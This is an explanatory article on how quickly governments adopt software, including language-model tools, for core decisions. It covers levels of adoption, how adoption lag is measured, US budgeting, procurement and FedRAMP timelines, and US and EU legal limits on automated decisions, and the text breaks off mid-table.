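# How fast governments adopt new software for core decisions

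## What counts as a government adopting software for a core decision?

Government adoption of software is the process by which ministries, agencies, courts and armed forces make a program part of their ordinary work. Modern states already use software for much of what they do, from calculating tax bills to matching faces at a border. Economists and sociologists have long studied how such tools spread. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies) have renewed interest in the subject, partly because in some scenarios AI runs much of government within a few years.

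Estimates of how fast governments adopt software differ widely, often because people are measuring different things. A ministry can give every employee a chatbot within months and still need years to change the program that calculates pensions, and both are commonly called adoption. To compare them, people need to agree on which decision they are studying, how much the software affects it, and when adoption begins and ends.

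### Core decisions

A core decision is an official decision that determines someone's money, rights, liberty or legal duties, or a state's budget, rules or use of force. Examples include granting a disability pension, assessing a company's tax, arresting a suspect, refusing a visa, setting the permitted level of a pollutant in drinking water, dividing next year's spending between hospitals and roads, and choosing a target for a missile. Chores such as summarising a news article for colleagues do not count.

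Governments have written similar definitions, though usually narrower ones. Canadian federal departments must follow special rules when they automate an "administrative decision", which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as any decision with the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes decisions on benefit claims, admission to the country, the approval of a medicine and even whether to open an investigation into someone's conduct. It excludes policy decisions, and the rules do not bind the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lists the purposes for which agencies should presume AI to be "high-impact".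 The list includes benefits, immigration, policing, sentencing and attacks that could injure people, but not budgets or the writing of regulations, and the memo exempts national security systems. "Core decision" is broader than either definition because a scenario in which AI comes to run a government has to include the treasury and the army.

What counts depends on the decision, not the kind of software, so even very old and simple programs qualify. For example, a program that applies a statutory formula to a tax return counts because it determines what somebody owes. The Canadian rules exclude such programs when the law leaves nothing to judge, as with an age limit of 18, but cover rule-based systems that replace human judgment. OMB's definition of AI excludes any system that runs only on rules people wrote. The same claims-processing program could therefore be counted in Canada but not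 in the United States, so differences between the two countries' totals partly reflect their definitions.

### Five levels, and one claim

In an invented case, a warehouse worker leaves her job and applies for unemployment benefit. Her eligibility depends on whether she earned enough over the past year and whether she left without good cause. Her employer says she resigned, but she says he cut her hours until she could no longer pay her rent. The table shows how her claim would be handled at each of five levels of adoption.

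| Level | What the software does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff have access | Nothing. The office has bought licences for an assistant that nobody on this team has opened | Reads the pay records and both statements, decides, writes the letter |
| 2. Staff use it | Turns the official's notes into a readable letter once the decision is made | Decides as before, then checks the wording |
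| 3. It advises on the decision | Gathers the pay records, sets the two accounts side by side with links to the documents, and suggests refusal | Opens the documents, telephones the employer, finds that the hours did fall, and grants the claim for reasons written from the file |
| 4. It is the principal basis of the decision | Recommends refusal and supplies a paragraph of reasons | Confirms that the name matches the file, approves, and pastes in the paragraph |
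| 5. It decides without a person | Refuses the claim and sends the letter | Sees nothing unless she appeals |

At the first two levels, the software does not affect whether she gets the money. A defence ministry that opens a chatbot platform to its staff, as the Pentagon has, is at level one on launch day, no matter how many people have logins.

Levels three and four are the hardest to tell apart, because the screen and the signature look the same in both. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, addresses this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo on how to interpret the "principal basis" test that agencies apply when they list their AI uses each year. OPM looks at what actually supplies the justification for the decision. An official who checks an AI summary against an applicant's documents, and would reach the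 same result from the documents alone, has used the software as advice. If the official's recorded reasons merely restate the software's, the software is the principal basis, even if the official formally signs off. OPM was writing about job applications, but the same reasoning also applies to benefit claims.

Outsiders can seldom apply this test, because it depends on what an official did in the minutes before clicking "approve". A high rate of agreement between officials and software proves little, because the software may simply be right. How often officials overrule the software when it is wrong would be much better evidence, but an agency has little reason to publish that. An office can also move from level three to level four without anyone choosing it, for example when a backlog cuts the time for each claim from thirty minutes to six and officials stop telephoning employers. Official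 categories do not always separate the two levels. "Partial automation" in the Government of Canada guide ranges from a system that gives an officer information to one that makes the final decision and leaves an officer to review it.

One programme may also operate at several levels. An office might let software grant straightforward claims on its own but send every likely refusal to an official, which is level five for some claimants and level three for the rest. A statement about adoption therefore needs to include the share of decisions made at each level.

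Adoption can look widespread or barely begun depending on whether a survey counts workers' own use of software or adoption by their organisations. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers, 568 of them in seven EU countries. In the EU group, 65% said they used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Neither figure shows whether the software played any part in a core decision. Some respondents may not have known what their employer had bought, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 46-point gap. The respondents came from an online panel and answered in English, so they are probably keener on technology than their colleagues, and neither percentage describes the EU's public workforce as a whole.

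### Where the clock starts and stops

Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming commercially available and its routine use at a stated level in a stated government task. Other writers choose different start and end points, which greatly changes the measured lag. Suppose researchers publish a method for analysing medical evidence in 2010, and a company sells a product based on it from 2013. A benefits agency decides to buy the product in 2017 and runs a first pilot in 2019. Half of its offices have the product by 2022, and by 2024 the agency uses it in most decisions. The lag in years is then any of the following, depending on the start and end points.

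| Clock starts at | First pilot (2019) | Half of offices (2022) | Majority of decisions (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (2010) | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Commercial release (2013) | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Decision to buy (2017) | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Two years and fourteen years are both accurate descriptions of this one project.

Commercial release is the fairest starting point for measuring how fast a government adopts software, since no agency could have bought the product sooner. Economists who compare countries over long periods tend to start from invention instead. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, measures the time from invention to a technology's arrival in a country. That suits a study of two centuries, but for a single government it includes the years that inventors and companies spent turning an idea into a product.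 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates these stages, defining invention as the development of new AI methods, innovation as the making of products from them, and adoption as the decision to use one. Starting from the decision to buy would leave out any delay before it, so an agency that hesitated for four years and then moved quickly would look fast.

The start date is still hard to set for AI, because products change every few months and the version on sale in the first year may be useless for the task. If a language model became accurate enough to weigh medical evidence only in its fourth version, counting from the first would blame the government for the vendor's delay. The count should start with the release of the first version that could do the job. People have to judge when that was, and reasonable people will differ by a year or two.

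Measured adoption can differ greatly depending on whether one counts offices or decisions. An office that uses new software for only one claim in twenty still counts as an adopter if the unit is the office. Economists call the share of potential users who have taken up a technology the extensive margin, and how much each of them uses it the intensive margin. The intensive margin matters more for core decisions, but records of it are much harder to find.

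Estimates of how long adoption takes can be compared only if they use the same start and end points. For example, people often repeat that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found three estimates of 17 years, but each measured a different period: from original research to use in practice, across four generations of research papers, and from a drug's discovery to its sale. Their agreement therefore means almost nothing. Of the 23 papers reviewed, only one took actual use in practice as its endpoint.

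### From release to routine use

Between the day a product goes on sale and the day officials use it as a matter of course, a government normally has to get through six stages:

1. The agency finds money for the software in a budget.
2. It makes the purchase, which often means publishing a request for offers, comparing bids and signing a contract.
3. Officials approve the software for use with the agency's data and for the particular task.
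4. Engineers connect it to the existing systems that hold the case files and send out the payments.
5. Staff train on it, and managers rewrite procedures around it.
6. Officials come to rely on it in deciding cases.

Approval involves more than one stage. OMB treats a system's security authorization and the acceptance of risk for a particular AI use as separate processes, so a program can be cleared to run on an agency's network and still lack approval for use in assessing claims. The other stages match the obstacles that researchers report. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists convoluted procurement, outdated systems, security needs, legal requirements and scarce technical staff in the US government. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has a similar list for governments generally: skills shortages, legacy systems, poor data governance and fragmented investment.

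Access spreads much faster than deeper adoption, partly because it doesn't require all six stages, as levels three to five do. A chatbot that staff open in a browser needs a budget, a contract and a security approval, but it barely interacts with the claims system, and nobody has to rely on it.

Adding up the average time for each stage can be misleading because stages overlap and repeat. Staff can train while the security review is under way, and a failed review can send an agency back to the contract stage. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that a far more capable AI system may also overtake a pilot before the pilot reaches full scale, and the agency then has to decide whether to begin again. Adding averages also hides uncertainty. One of the 17-year estimates in medicine was a sum of separate studies, one of which had found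 a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues included that range, the total became 17 to 23 years.

Reliance is the least documented stage. Contracts and approvals leave signed or dated records, but officials come to trust a tool, or stop checking it, case by case.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption across many offices tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Hardly any offices have the new tool for a while, then adoption climbs steeply, and it levels off when only the stragglers are left. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest. Fink and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation. In one, adopters differ, and those with the most to gain or the best-trained staff go first. In the other, users affect one another, because each new adopter reduces the uncertainty for the rest. *Technology Diffusion and Organizational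 Learning*, a study of business computing, explains the slow start more practically: firms put off complex technology until they have the know-how to run it. Benefits agencies seem to do the same.

Three numbers describe the curve: its final height, its steepness and when it reaches half its final height. Early on, nobody can be confident of the final height. If 10 of 200 offices have adopted the software, adoption might eventually reach all 200 or stop at 15. At level five, adoption may stay low permanently if the law requires a person to decide every refusal. Each level has its own curve, and access can be nearly complete before adoption at level four has begun to rise.

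The S-curve also describes the number of users better than the amount of use. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which draws on data for about 115 technologies in over 150 countries, reports that the pattern breaks down when the measure includes intensity of use. An S-curve fitted to the number of offices using software is therefore a doubtful basis for predicting the share of decisions made with it.

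### Unfinished and abandoned projects

Suppose ten agencies start the same project in the same year. Four finish, after three, four, five and six years. Ten years on, three are still working on it and three have given up. A researcher who looks only at completed projects will report an average of four and a half years, but that average leaves out the six agencies that still do not have the software in routine use.

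Statisticians call the three projects still running censored cases. They will take more than ten years, but no one knows how much more, and the estimate should include that minimum. Abandoned projects need different handling because some will never end in adoption. If an agency later tries again, the time to adoption is still measured from commercial release and includes both attempts.

Stern and Simes, in a study that Morris and colleagues collected, followed research projects from approval by an Australian hospital's ethics committee to first publication. For projects with positive results, the range was 3.9 to 5.7 years. For those with negative or inconclusive results, it began at 6.9 years and had no upper limit. Someone who timed only published papers would miss that there was no upper limit. The same mistake is easy to make with government AI projects, including those outside the United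 States. The OECD (2025), introducing a study of 200 government uses of AI, noted that many initiatives remain in their pilot phase.

A sample can also have the opposite bias. Auditors tend to look into projects that are in trouble, so a sample drawn from their reports will make governments seem slower than they are. For language models, though, the main danger is underestimating the lag because the products are so new. If a product went on sale in January 2023, every government that had finished adopting it by December 2026 did so in under four years, because any slower adoption would still be unfinished.

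## How long does it take a government to fund and buy software?

An American agency can buy a small software subscription in about two months if it already has the money and a suitable contract to order from. A large custom system can take two to three years, and the agency spends more than half of that time waiting for funding.

### Getting the money

US agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so planning for fiscal 2029 starts in the spring of 2027. Each agency sends its request to the Office of Management and Budget, which trims or approves it. The president then sends a combined budget to Congress, which should pass the spending laws before October. An official who finds a useful product in December 2026 has already missed the fiscal 2028 request. If the purchase needs a new line in the budget, the money will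 arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months later.

Many purchases avoid this wait, because most offices already have some money for software and can drop one product to pay for another. That works for a subscription but rarely for a system costing tens of millions of dollars.

Congress also often misses its October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding. Such laws funded the whole of fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025). Fiscal 2027 began under another, which lasts until 11 December 2026. It forbids agencies to use the money to start or resume any project or activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). An agency that expected to begin a new claims system on 1 October must therefore wait at least 71 days, though it can keep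 paying to maintain the old one. Congress can make exceptions, and this law lets the Pentagon spend up to $2.85 billion on national security systems despite the ban.

Multi-year funding removes this yearly risk, but agencies may still spend it slowly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, received a large multi-year sum under a 2022 law. Bracken (2026) reported in *Inflation Reduction Act funds dwindling, but IRS still has billions for tech* that, four years later, the IRS had spent 64% of the sum and had $8.6 billion left for technology and operations support. The law lets the IRS spend the money until 2031, so the remaining balance is partly planned.

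Other countries budget differently. The British government, for example, sets departments' budgets several years ahead in spending reviews. Departments can count on their money for longer, but an idea that comes up just after a review may have to compete for funds that ministers have already allocated.

### From a need to a signed contract

An agency first describes what it needs. For software that helps with benefit claims, staff decide which files it must read, how accurate it must be and which existing systems it must work with. They also research the market, estimate the cost and choose a type of contract. The agency then publishes a request for offers, and companies submit proposals. Evaluators judge whether each proposal would work and whether its price is reasonable. They often negotiate with the leading bidders and ask for revised offers. Finally, a contracting officer picks the winner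 and signs the contract.

Award lead time covers only part of the time it takes a government to fund and buy software. *Reducing procurement administrative lead time using modern business practices* (Wooten, 2021), a memo from OMB's procurement office, defined it for the whole federal government as the time from the request for offers to the award. This excludes the earlier work of deciding what to ask for. The Interior Business Center, which buys on behalf of other agencies, starts counting when a contracting officer accepts a complete purchase package, including the market research and proof of funding. Two offices that quote a "lead time" may therefore be measuring different periods.

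A losing bidder can protest, most often to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. A timely protest there usually stops the buying agency from going ahead until GAO rules. GAO has 100 days to decide, and it met that limit in every case in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report, GAO (2025). Companies filed 1,688 cases that year. GAO upheld 14% of those it decided on the merits, according to a table in Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). Agencies often give way before a ruling, and counting those cases, protesters got some relief 52% of the time. An agency that gives way may have to repeat the evaluation, which takes longer than the protest. Companies can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* found that cases there rose while GAO's fell.

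Award lead time does not include delays from a bid protest filed after the contract is signed, even though the agency still cannot use the software it bought.

### How many days purchases take

The best historical baseline is GAO's *Information Technology* (1995). GAO drew a random sample of the information technology (IT) contract awards federal agencies announced between January 1990 and September 1992, and asked the contracting officers to fill in a questionnaire from their files. The response rate was 81%, and the responses covered 2,720 contracts worth almost $16 billion. GAO measured the time from the contracting office's first involvement to the award, and reported averages.

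| | $25,000 to $250,000 | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average days, all contracts | 158 | 669 |
| Average days, one supplier without competition | 150 | 295 |
| Average days, open competition | 184 | 708 |
| Share that drew a protest | 3% | 44% |
| Share of all contracts | 70% | 2% |
| Share of all dollars | 1% | 86% |

Competition made little difference to how long small purchases took, but the largest purchases took more than twice as long when they were competed. Competition may not have caused all of that 413-day difference, because agencies tend to skip it when only one company can do the work, and such purchases leave less to decide. The averages for the top size band are also rough, since the sample contained only 46 contracts of that size.

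Among the largest contracts, those that drew a protest took 222 days longer to award than the rest, but the protests may not explain all of that difference. About 85% of the protested contracts were open competitions, and in almost 70% the agency weighed quality as well as price, both of which slow a purchase even without a protest. Delays were even longer when the request for offers changed partway through, averaging 406 days for the largest contracts. Some of that delay must also come from the purchases being harder, though agencies that cannot say clearly what they need probably do lose months to such changes.

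Mid-sized contracts, worth $2.5 million to $25 million, took 579 days on average when they were mainly for software, compared with 357 for hardware and 284 for support services. GAO could not explain the difference and listed it as a question for further research. Software may take longer because an agency has to describe its own work in detail to specify a program, whereas it can specify a computer by its speed and memory.

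In the early 1990s, agencies needed permission from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, for most large IT purchases, and getting it took 60 to 90 days. Congress abolished this requirement in 1996.

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) is a newer study with a much larger sample of about 235,000 Pentagon contracts and orders, each worth more than $250,000. From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the median award lead time rose from 185 to 255 days for those worth at least $50 million and fell from 36 to 29 days for the rest.

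The difference between the 158 days of the 1990s and the 29 days in the 2024 study does not show that buying has become five times faster, because the two studies measure different things. The 2024 study counts days only from the request for offers. For the smallest contracts in the 1995 study, an average of 57 of the 158 days passed between an early notice to companies and the request itself, so the 2024 method would have counted at most 101 days for those purchases. The 2024 study also covers everything the Pentagon buys, from ships to food, and reports medians, which a few very slow purchases barely affect.

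Orders under existing contracts also pull the median down. They made up 78% of the awards. When an order uses prices already fixed in the contract and leaves nothing to negotiate, Wooten's rules treat the request and the award as happening on the same day, so the lead time is zero. Almost 90% of the orders placed by the Defense Logistics Agency, which restocks supplies partly by computer, recorded the same date for both. Separating orders from new contracts gives a more useful picture:

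| Value | New contract, median days | Order under an existing contract, median days |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $10 million | 90 | 18 |
| $10 million to $50 million | 132 | 76 |
| $50 million to $250 million | 213 | 134 |
| $250 million or more | 322 | 129 |

The median for IT purchases of all sizes was 25 days, which suggests that choosing a supplier seldom holds up an ordinary software purchase.

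Both studies understate delays because they cover only purchases that ended in a signed contract. Records of the period before the request for offers are also poor. The Pentagon set up a database in 2019 to track its largest purchases through twelve milestones, four of them before the request. In fiscal 2022 it held 110 awards, while the main federal contract database showed 845 that should have been in it.

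Civilian agencies matter more for benefits and taxes. Gill and Hawkins (2021), in *How Long Does It Take to Award a Government Contract?*, compiled more than five million federal contract records from fiscal 2018 to 2020. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Labor were among the fastest agencies. A contract's value, the number of offers, the type of product and the number of days left in the fiscal year all helped to predict its lead time. Much federal money expires when the fiscal year ends on 30 September, which gives officials a strong reason to sign before then. Agencies may therefore have awarded some contracts quickly because of this deadline rather than because they were better at buying.

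Gill and Hawkins also predicted the time from an approved purchase request to the award for 2,960 IRS contracts, with an average error of about 15 days. Of their predictions, 87% were within 30 days of the actual time, so the wait for contracts like these is fairly predictable once someone has approved the request. They cite an industry survey in which companies took about 5 days from request to order for simple purchases and 14 for complex ones. Companies can usually go back to a supplier they know without inviting its rivals to bid, so those figures are better compared with the Pentagon's 18-day orders than with its new contracts.

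Since Wooten's memo, agencies have had to record request and award dates for all larger contracts, so anyone can use the public database to calculate the median time between them for later years. But the quality of the records is a concern. GAO found that most agencies reporting procurement data in 2023 had either not completed a required data-quality report or left parts of it out (Lyskawa 2025, *GAO Says Agencies' Procurement Data Reports Are Lacking*).

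The clearest figures for Europe are legal minimums. Under EU law, an authority running an open competition above a set value must normally give companies at least 35 days to bid, or 30 if they can submit electronically. It must then wait at least 10 days between announcing the winner and signing the contract. An open competition in the EU therefore normally takes at least 40 days, even if the evaluation takes no time. In the UK, the wait before signing is eight working days. These minimums don't measure how long a typical software purchase takes in France or Britain, and the American medians are a poor substitute because the rules and the mix of purchases differ.

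### Shortcuts

The most common shortcut is the framework contract, which fixes the general terms and often the prices so that agencies can place orders later without starting again. Britain's G-Cloud has worked this way for cloud software since 2012. Setting up the framework itself is slow. At the Pentagon, the median time was 179 days, and for contracts worth $50 million or more it reached 300 days in fiscal 2022.

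A government can use a framework only to buy software that its terms cover, which favours standard products. Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) reports that the average new order under contracts open to the whole US government was worth $429,000 in fiscal 2025. That is enough for many chatbot licences but too little for a new pension payment system.

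Under OneGov, which GSA began in 2025, GSA negotiates one price with a software maker on behalf of every agency. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. At that price an agency needs no new money and has little reason to compare bids, so funding and bidding, two of the slowest steps, take almost no time. Both steps return when the offer ends and the agency has to find the full price in its budget. By then thousands of staff may rely on the product, which weakens the agency's position in any negotiation. Even with a $1 licence, the agency still has to pay to connect the software to case files and complete its own security approval.

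Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in December 2017 to reduce the budget delay by letting agencies apply at any time of year for money to replace old systems. Its acting director, Jessie Posilkin, said in GovCIO Media's *Technology Modernization Fund Awaits Congress’ Next Move* that it helps where "agencies can't afford to wait on budget and procurement cycles". The evidence supports her on budgets but much less on procurement. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examined 177 contract awards and changes made with the fund's money and found that agencies had used competition for 87% of them.

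The fund is also small, and it mostly makes loans. By June 2025 it had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects over seven years, while federal agencies spend more than $100 billion on IT every year. Agencies normally have to start repaying within a year and finish within five, so the cost ends up in their ordinary budgets. Some agencies have had to repay only part of the money, but since May 2025 GSA has given priority to projects that will repay in full. Most of the 68 projects were still running in June 2025, and agencies had cancelled seven.

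Even flexible money depends on Congress. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) lost its authority to make new investments for more than a month, starting in December 2025 (Nextgov, *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September*, 2026). Congress renewed the authority until 30 September 2026, then extended it again in the autumn stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). By early October the fund had announced another $83 million for four projects at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, including work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own (Will, *New TMF investments*, 2026).

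The general rules may also change. In June 2026 the Trump administration began the formal process of rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for buying (Wakeman, 2026, *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*). The first four proposals cover competition, planning, cancelled contracts and protests (Law360, *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*). They might shorten some of these steps, but they came too late to affect the figures above.

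### Two purchases in days

Suppose a benefits office wants a $400,000 subscription to a program that searches case files. It has the money, and a framework contract already covers the product. Managers elsewhere in the agency want an $80 million custom system to process claims. They need a new budget line, a stopgap funding law delays the start, and a losing bidder protests.

| Step | Small subscription | Large custom system |
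|---|---|---|
| Budget request and approval | 0 | 548 |
| Describing the need and comparing products | 30 | 0 (done during the budget step) |
| Waiting for a stopgap law to end | 0 | 71 |
| Request for offers to signature | 25 | 262 |
| Protest | 0 | 100 |
| Total days | 55 | 981 |

The 30 days are an assumption. The 25 days are the Pentagon's median for IT, and the 262 days are its fiscal 2022 median for new competitive contracts worth $50 million or more, including those for ships and aircraft. The 71 days are the length of the autumn 2026 stopgap, and the 100 days are the maximum GAO may take to decide a protest. Because the total adds up medians, it is only an illustration and does not forecast how long a purchase will take.

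Small changes in circumstances can change these totals a lot. If no framework covers the subscription and the office needs a new contract, its total rises to 120 days, because small contracts take a median of 90 days. If the office has no money and has to ask for a new budget line, the total is at least 573 days, so a cheap tool can wait almost as long as an expensive one. The large system would take 810 days without the stopgap and the protest. The agency could cut the original 981 days to about 720 by running the competition while it waits for Congress and signing only if the money arrives, but companies would then have to prepare costly bids for a contract that might never exist.

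Agencies have sometimes moved much faster. In Wooten's memo, the US immigration enforcement agency took 79 days to buy a $12.4 million subscription for training software. The Department of Veterans Affairs took 72 days to award a contract of about $78 million to modernise its website, after asking bidders to demonstrate their skills in timed sessions. Wooten chose these cases to promote such methods, so they are not typical, but they show that the rules allow an agency to award a large software contract in under three months once it has the money and knows what it wants.

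## What must be cleared before software may be used on a decision?

A US agency that has signed a contract still needs two kinds of permission before the software can affect anyone's case. Security officials must agree that the program is safe to run with the agency's data, and someone must establish that the law and the agency's own rules let the program influence the decision. At least the final stage of the security check has become much faster since 2024. The legal requirements range from none, for a chatbot that tidies letters, to a ban on letting a machine decide.

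### Permission to run the software

An authorization to operate is a senior official's signed acceptance of the risk of running a system with the agency's data. Before the official signs, staff record what the system does and what data it holds, and choose security controls from a federal catalogue. An assessor then tests whether the controls work and lists the remaining weaknesses, such as a supplier taking ten days to fix a known flaw. The official decides whether the risk from those weaknesses is acceptable.

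The government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could share one assessment of each cloud product instead of repeating each other's work hundreds of times. On the traditional route, a company finds an agency willing to sponsor it, pays an independent assessor, obtains that agency's authorization and then waits for FedRAMP's final review. Other agencies can reuse the file, but each still signs its own authorization.

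By late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for approval through this route, according to FedRAMP (2025), and the program had approved little more than 350 in 13 years. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that authorizations took about five weeks, down from more than a year, and credited FedRAMP 20x, a new process that relies on automated tests.

Judging by FedRAMP's own figures, though, most of the old delay was probably time spent in the queue. In fiscal 2025 it approved 131 services by the traditional route and only 13 through 20x. It had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board had told reviewers to stop trying to eliminate every risk and to check that agencies had the information to judge for themselves. The five weeks also cover only the final review, so they are a poor guide to how long a company needs from start to finish.

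| What is timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's final review, traditional route | Over 1 year, at times nearly 2 (late 2024) | Under 30 days (September 2025) |
| Whole traditional process, once a company has a sponsor | 2 to 3 years | No comparable figure |
| 20x pilot, from opening day to first approvals | Did not exist | About 2 months (summer 2025) |
| Approval of a major change to a service | 4 to 12 months (2023) | No advance approval, if the company opts to notify agencies instead (since February 2026) |

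Under 20x, a company needs no sponsor, and automated measurements of its security replace much of the written description. The two months in the table are a best case. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications between 30 May and 18 August 2025 and finished reviewing 13 of them in that phase, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The other 13 were still unfinished when the phase ended, so its results don't include their full review times. Some of them waited through a 43-day government shutdown, when FedRAMP could not meet with the companies.

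The permanent version also arrived late. FedRAMP had planned to open it to ordinary business software by the end of March 2026, but it opened on 31 August, according to Schellman (2026), a firm that carries out such assessments. About two months later, the AI search company Perplexity earned the first full certification at Class C, the level that most products need. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that nearly 100 products were then in the process. How long a typical 20x approval takes won't be clear until most of them finish.

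Approving changes to a product matters as much as the first approval, because AI companies replace their models every few months. An authorization covers a system as it was when assessed, and a major change normally requires a new assessment. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, puts the time to approve a change at 4 to 12 months, though its figure may lean towards the bad cases. If it is roughly right, an agency whose supplier released a new model every four months would always have been one to three versions behind. Since February 2026, companies have been able to notify agencies of a major change without asking for approval first, which could remove most of that gap.

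Other countries have similar arrangements but don't seem to publish comparable timings. In Australia, for instance, independent assessors check cloud services against a government security manual, and each agency then decides whether to accept the risk.

### ChatGPT at the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to more than three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first. Officials said ChatGPT would soon follow, but it did not go live until 31 August 2026, almost nine months after the platform opened (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the wait to "months of security testing".

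The testing took at most nine months, and may have taken less because the Pentagon was also renegotiating its contracts with AI companies in early 2026. Its plan to add ChatGPT was public by 9 February, 203 days before the launch, and the testing probably filled much of that period. The product had to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT also holds a pilot 20x certification from FedRAMP, but the Pentagon applies its own scale as well.

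The Pentagon brought ChatGPT to level one on this platform three years and nine months after the chatbot's public release in November 2022. Staff received a reduced version with chat, files and shared projects, and other features were to come later. Officials presented it as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The security approval did not cover whether an officer may rely on it to discharge a soldier or refuse a pension.

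### Permission to influence a decision

In US federal agencies, the requirements depend mainly on whether the use is high-impact. OMB's 2025 memo sets minimum practices for such uses. For example, a federal office might want software to recommend whether to grant disability pensions, with officials normally following the recommendation. The office must first test the software under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment, which someone who did not build the software must review. It must also seek the views of the people affected, train the staff who will use the software, keep monitoring its results, and let claimants have a person reconsider a refusal.

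Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the software. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, and small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. No one seems to have published how long the steps take, and agencies' reports on whether they have completed the steps have large gaps.

The duties begin at level four. An office can avoid them by calling its software advisory, which gives it a reason to describe a borderline use as level three. Brookings found that agencies removed 32 uses from the stricter category between 2024 and 2025. In more than half of those cases, the agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of those descriptions are surely accurate, but outsiders can't check them.

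The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 usually requires an agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. The agency publishes the proposed form, takes comments for 60 days, revises the form and sends it to OMB, which takes comments for another 30 days and has up to 60 days to decide. According to Brookings, the whole process takes six to nine months. The formal periods take up three or four of those months, and agencies spend the rest on drafting and internal review.

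The Act rarely delays a chatbot for staff, because an agency can ask its own employees about their work without OMB approval. It matters more when an office redesigns a claim form so that software can read it, or wants to ask claimants whether an automated letter made sense. Each new round of questions may need another approval, which makes it hard to improve a system a little every month.

European law goes further and forbids some uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, with exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when the decision is necessary for a contract, or when a national or EU law authorises the automation and protects the person's rights. The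 last exception is the most useful to governments, because a government with a majority in parliament can pass the law it needs, so the ban lasts only as long as that takes.

The ban may also cover some decisions that a person signs. In 2023 the court heard the case of a woman refused a loan after a poor score from Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office at level four might be breaking the rule even though an official clicks "approve" every time. How closely officials must review a case to avoid the ban is still unclear.

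Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automatic decision only where another law permits it and the official would have had neither discretion nor any room for assessment. A town has discretion over whether a café may put tables on the pavement, so under the Act software can advise on that decision but can't make it, however accurate it is. Tax offices and social insurance agencies work under looser rules and may fully automate a decision if nothing in the case requires an official. For example, if a taxpayer writes an explanation in the box provided for it on the return, the case goes to an official.

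The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly sets conditions on how AI may be used. It classes AI as high-risk when it helps decide public benefits, asylum claims, police matters or court cases, among other uses. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and assign trained staff to supervise it. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, and it does not count ordinary tax administration as law enforcement.

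These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as originally passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A European benefits agency can therefore start using such a system in 2026 without meeting the high-risk duties, though the GDPR already applies. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned a few practices, including predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality.

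| Rule | Effect | Levels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate, FedRAMP | Delays use | All five |
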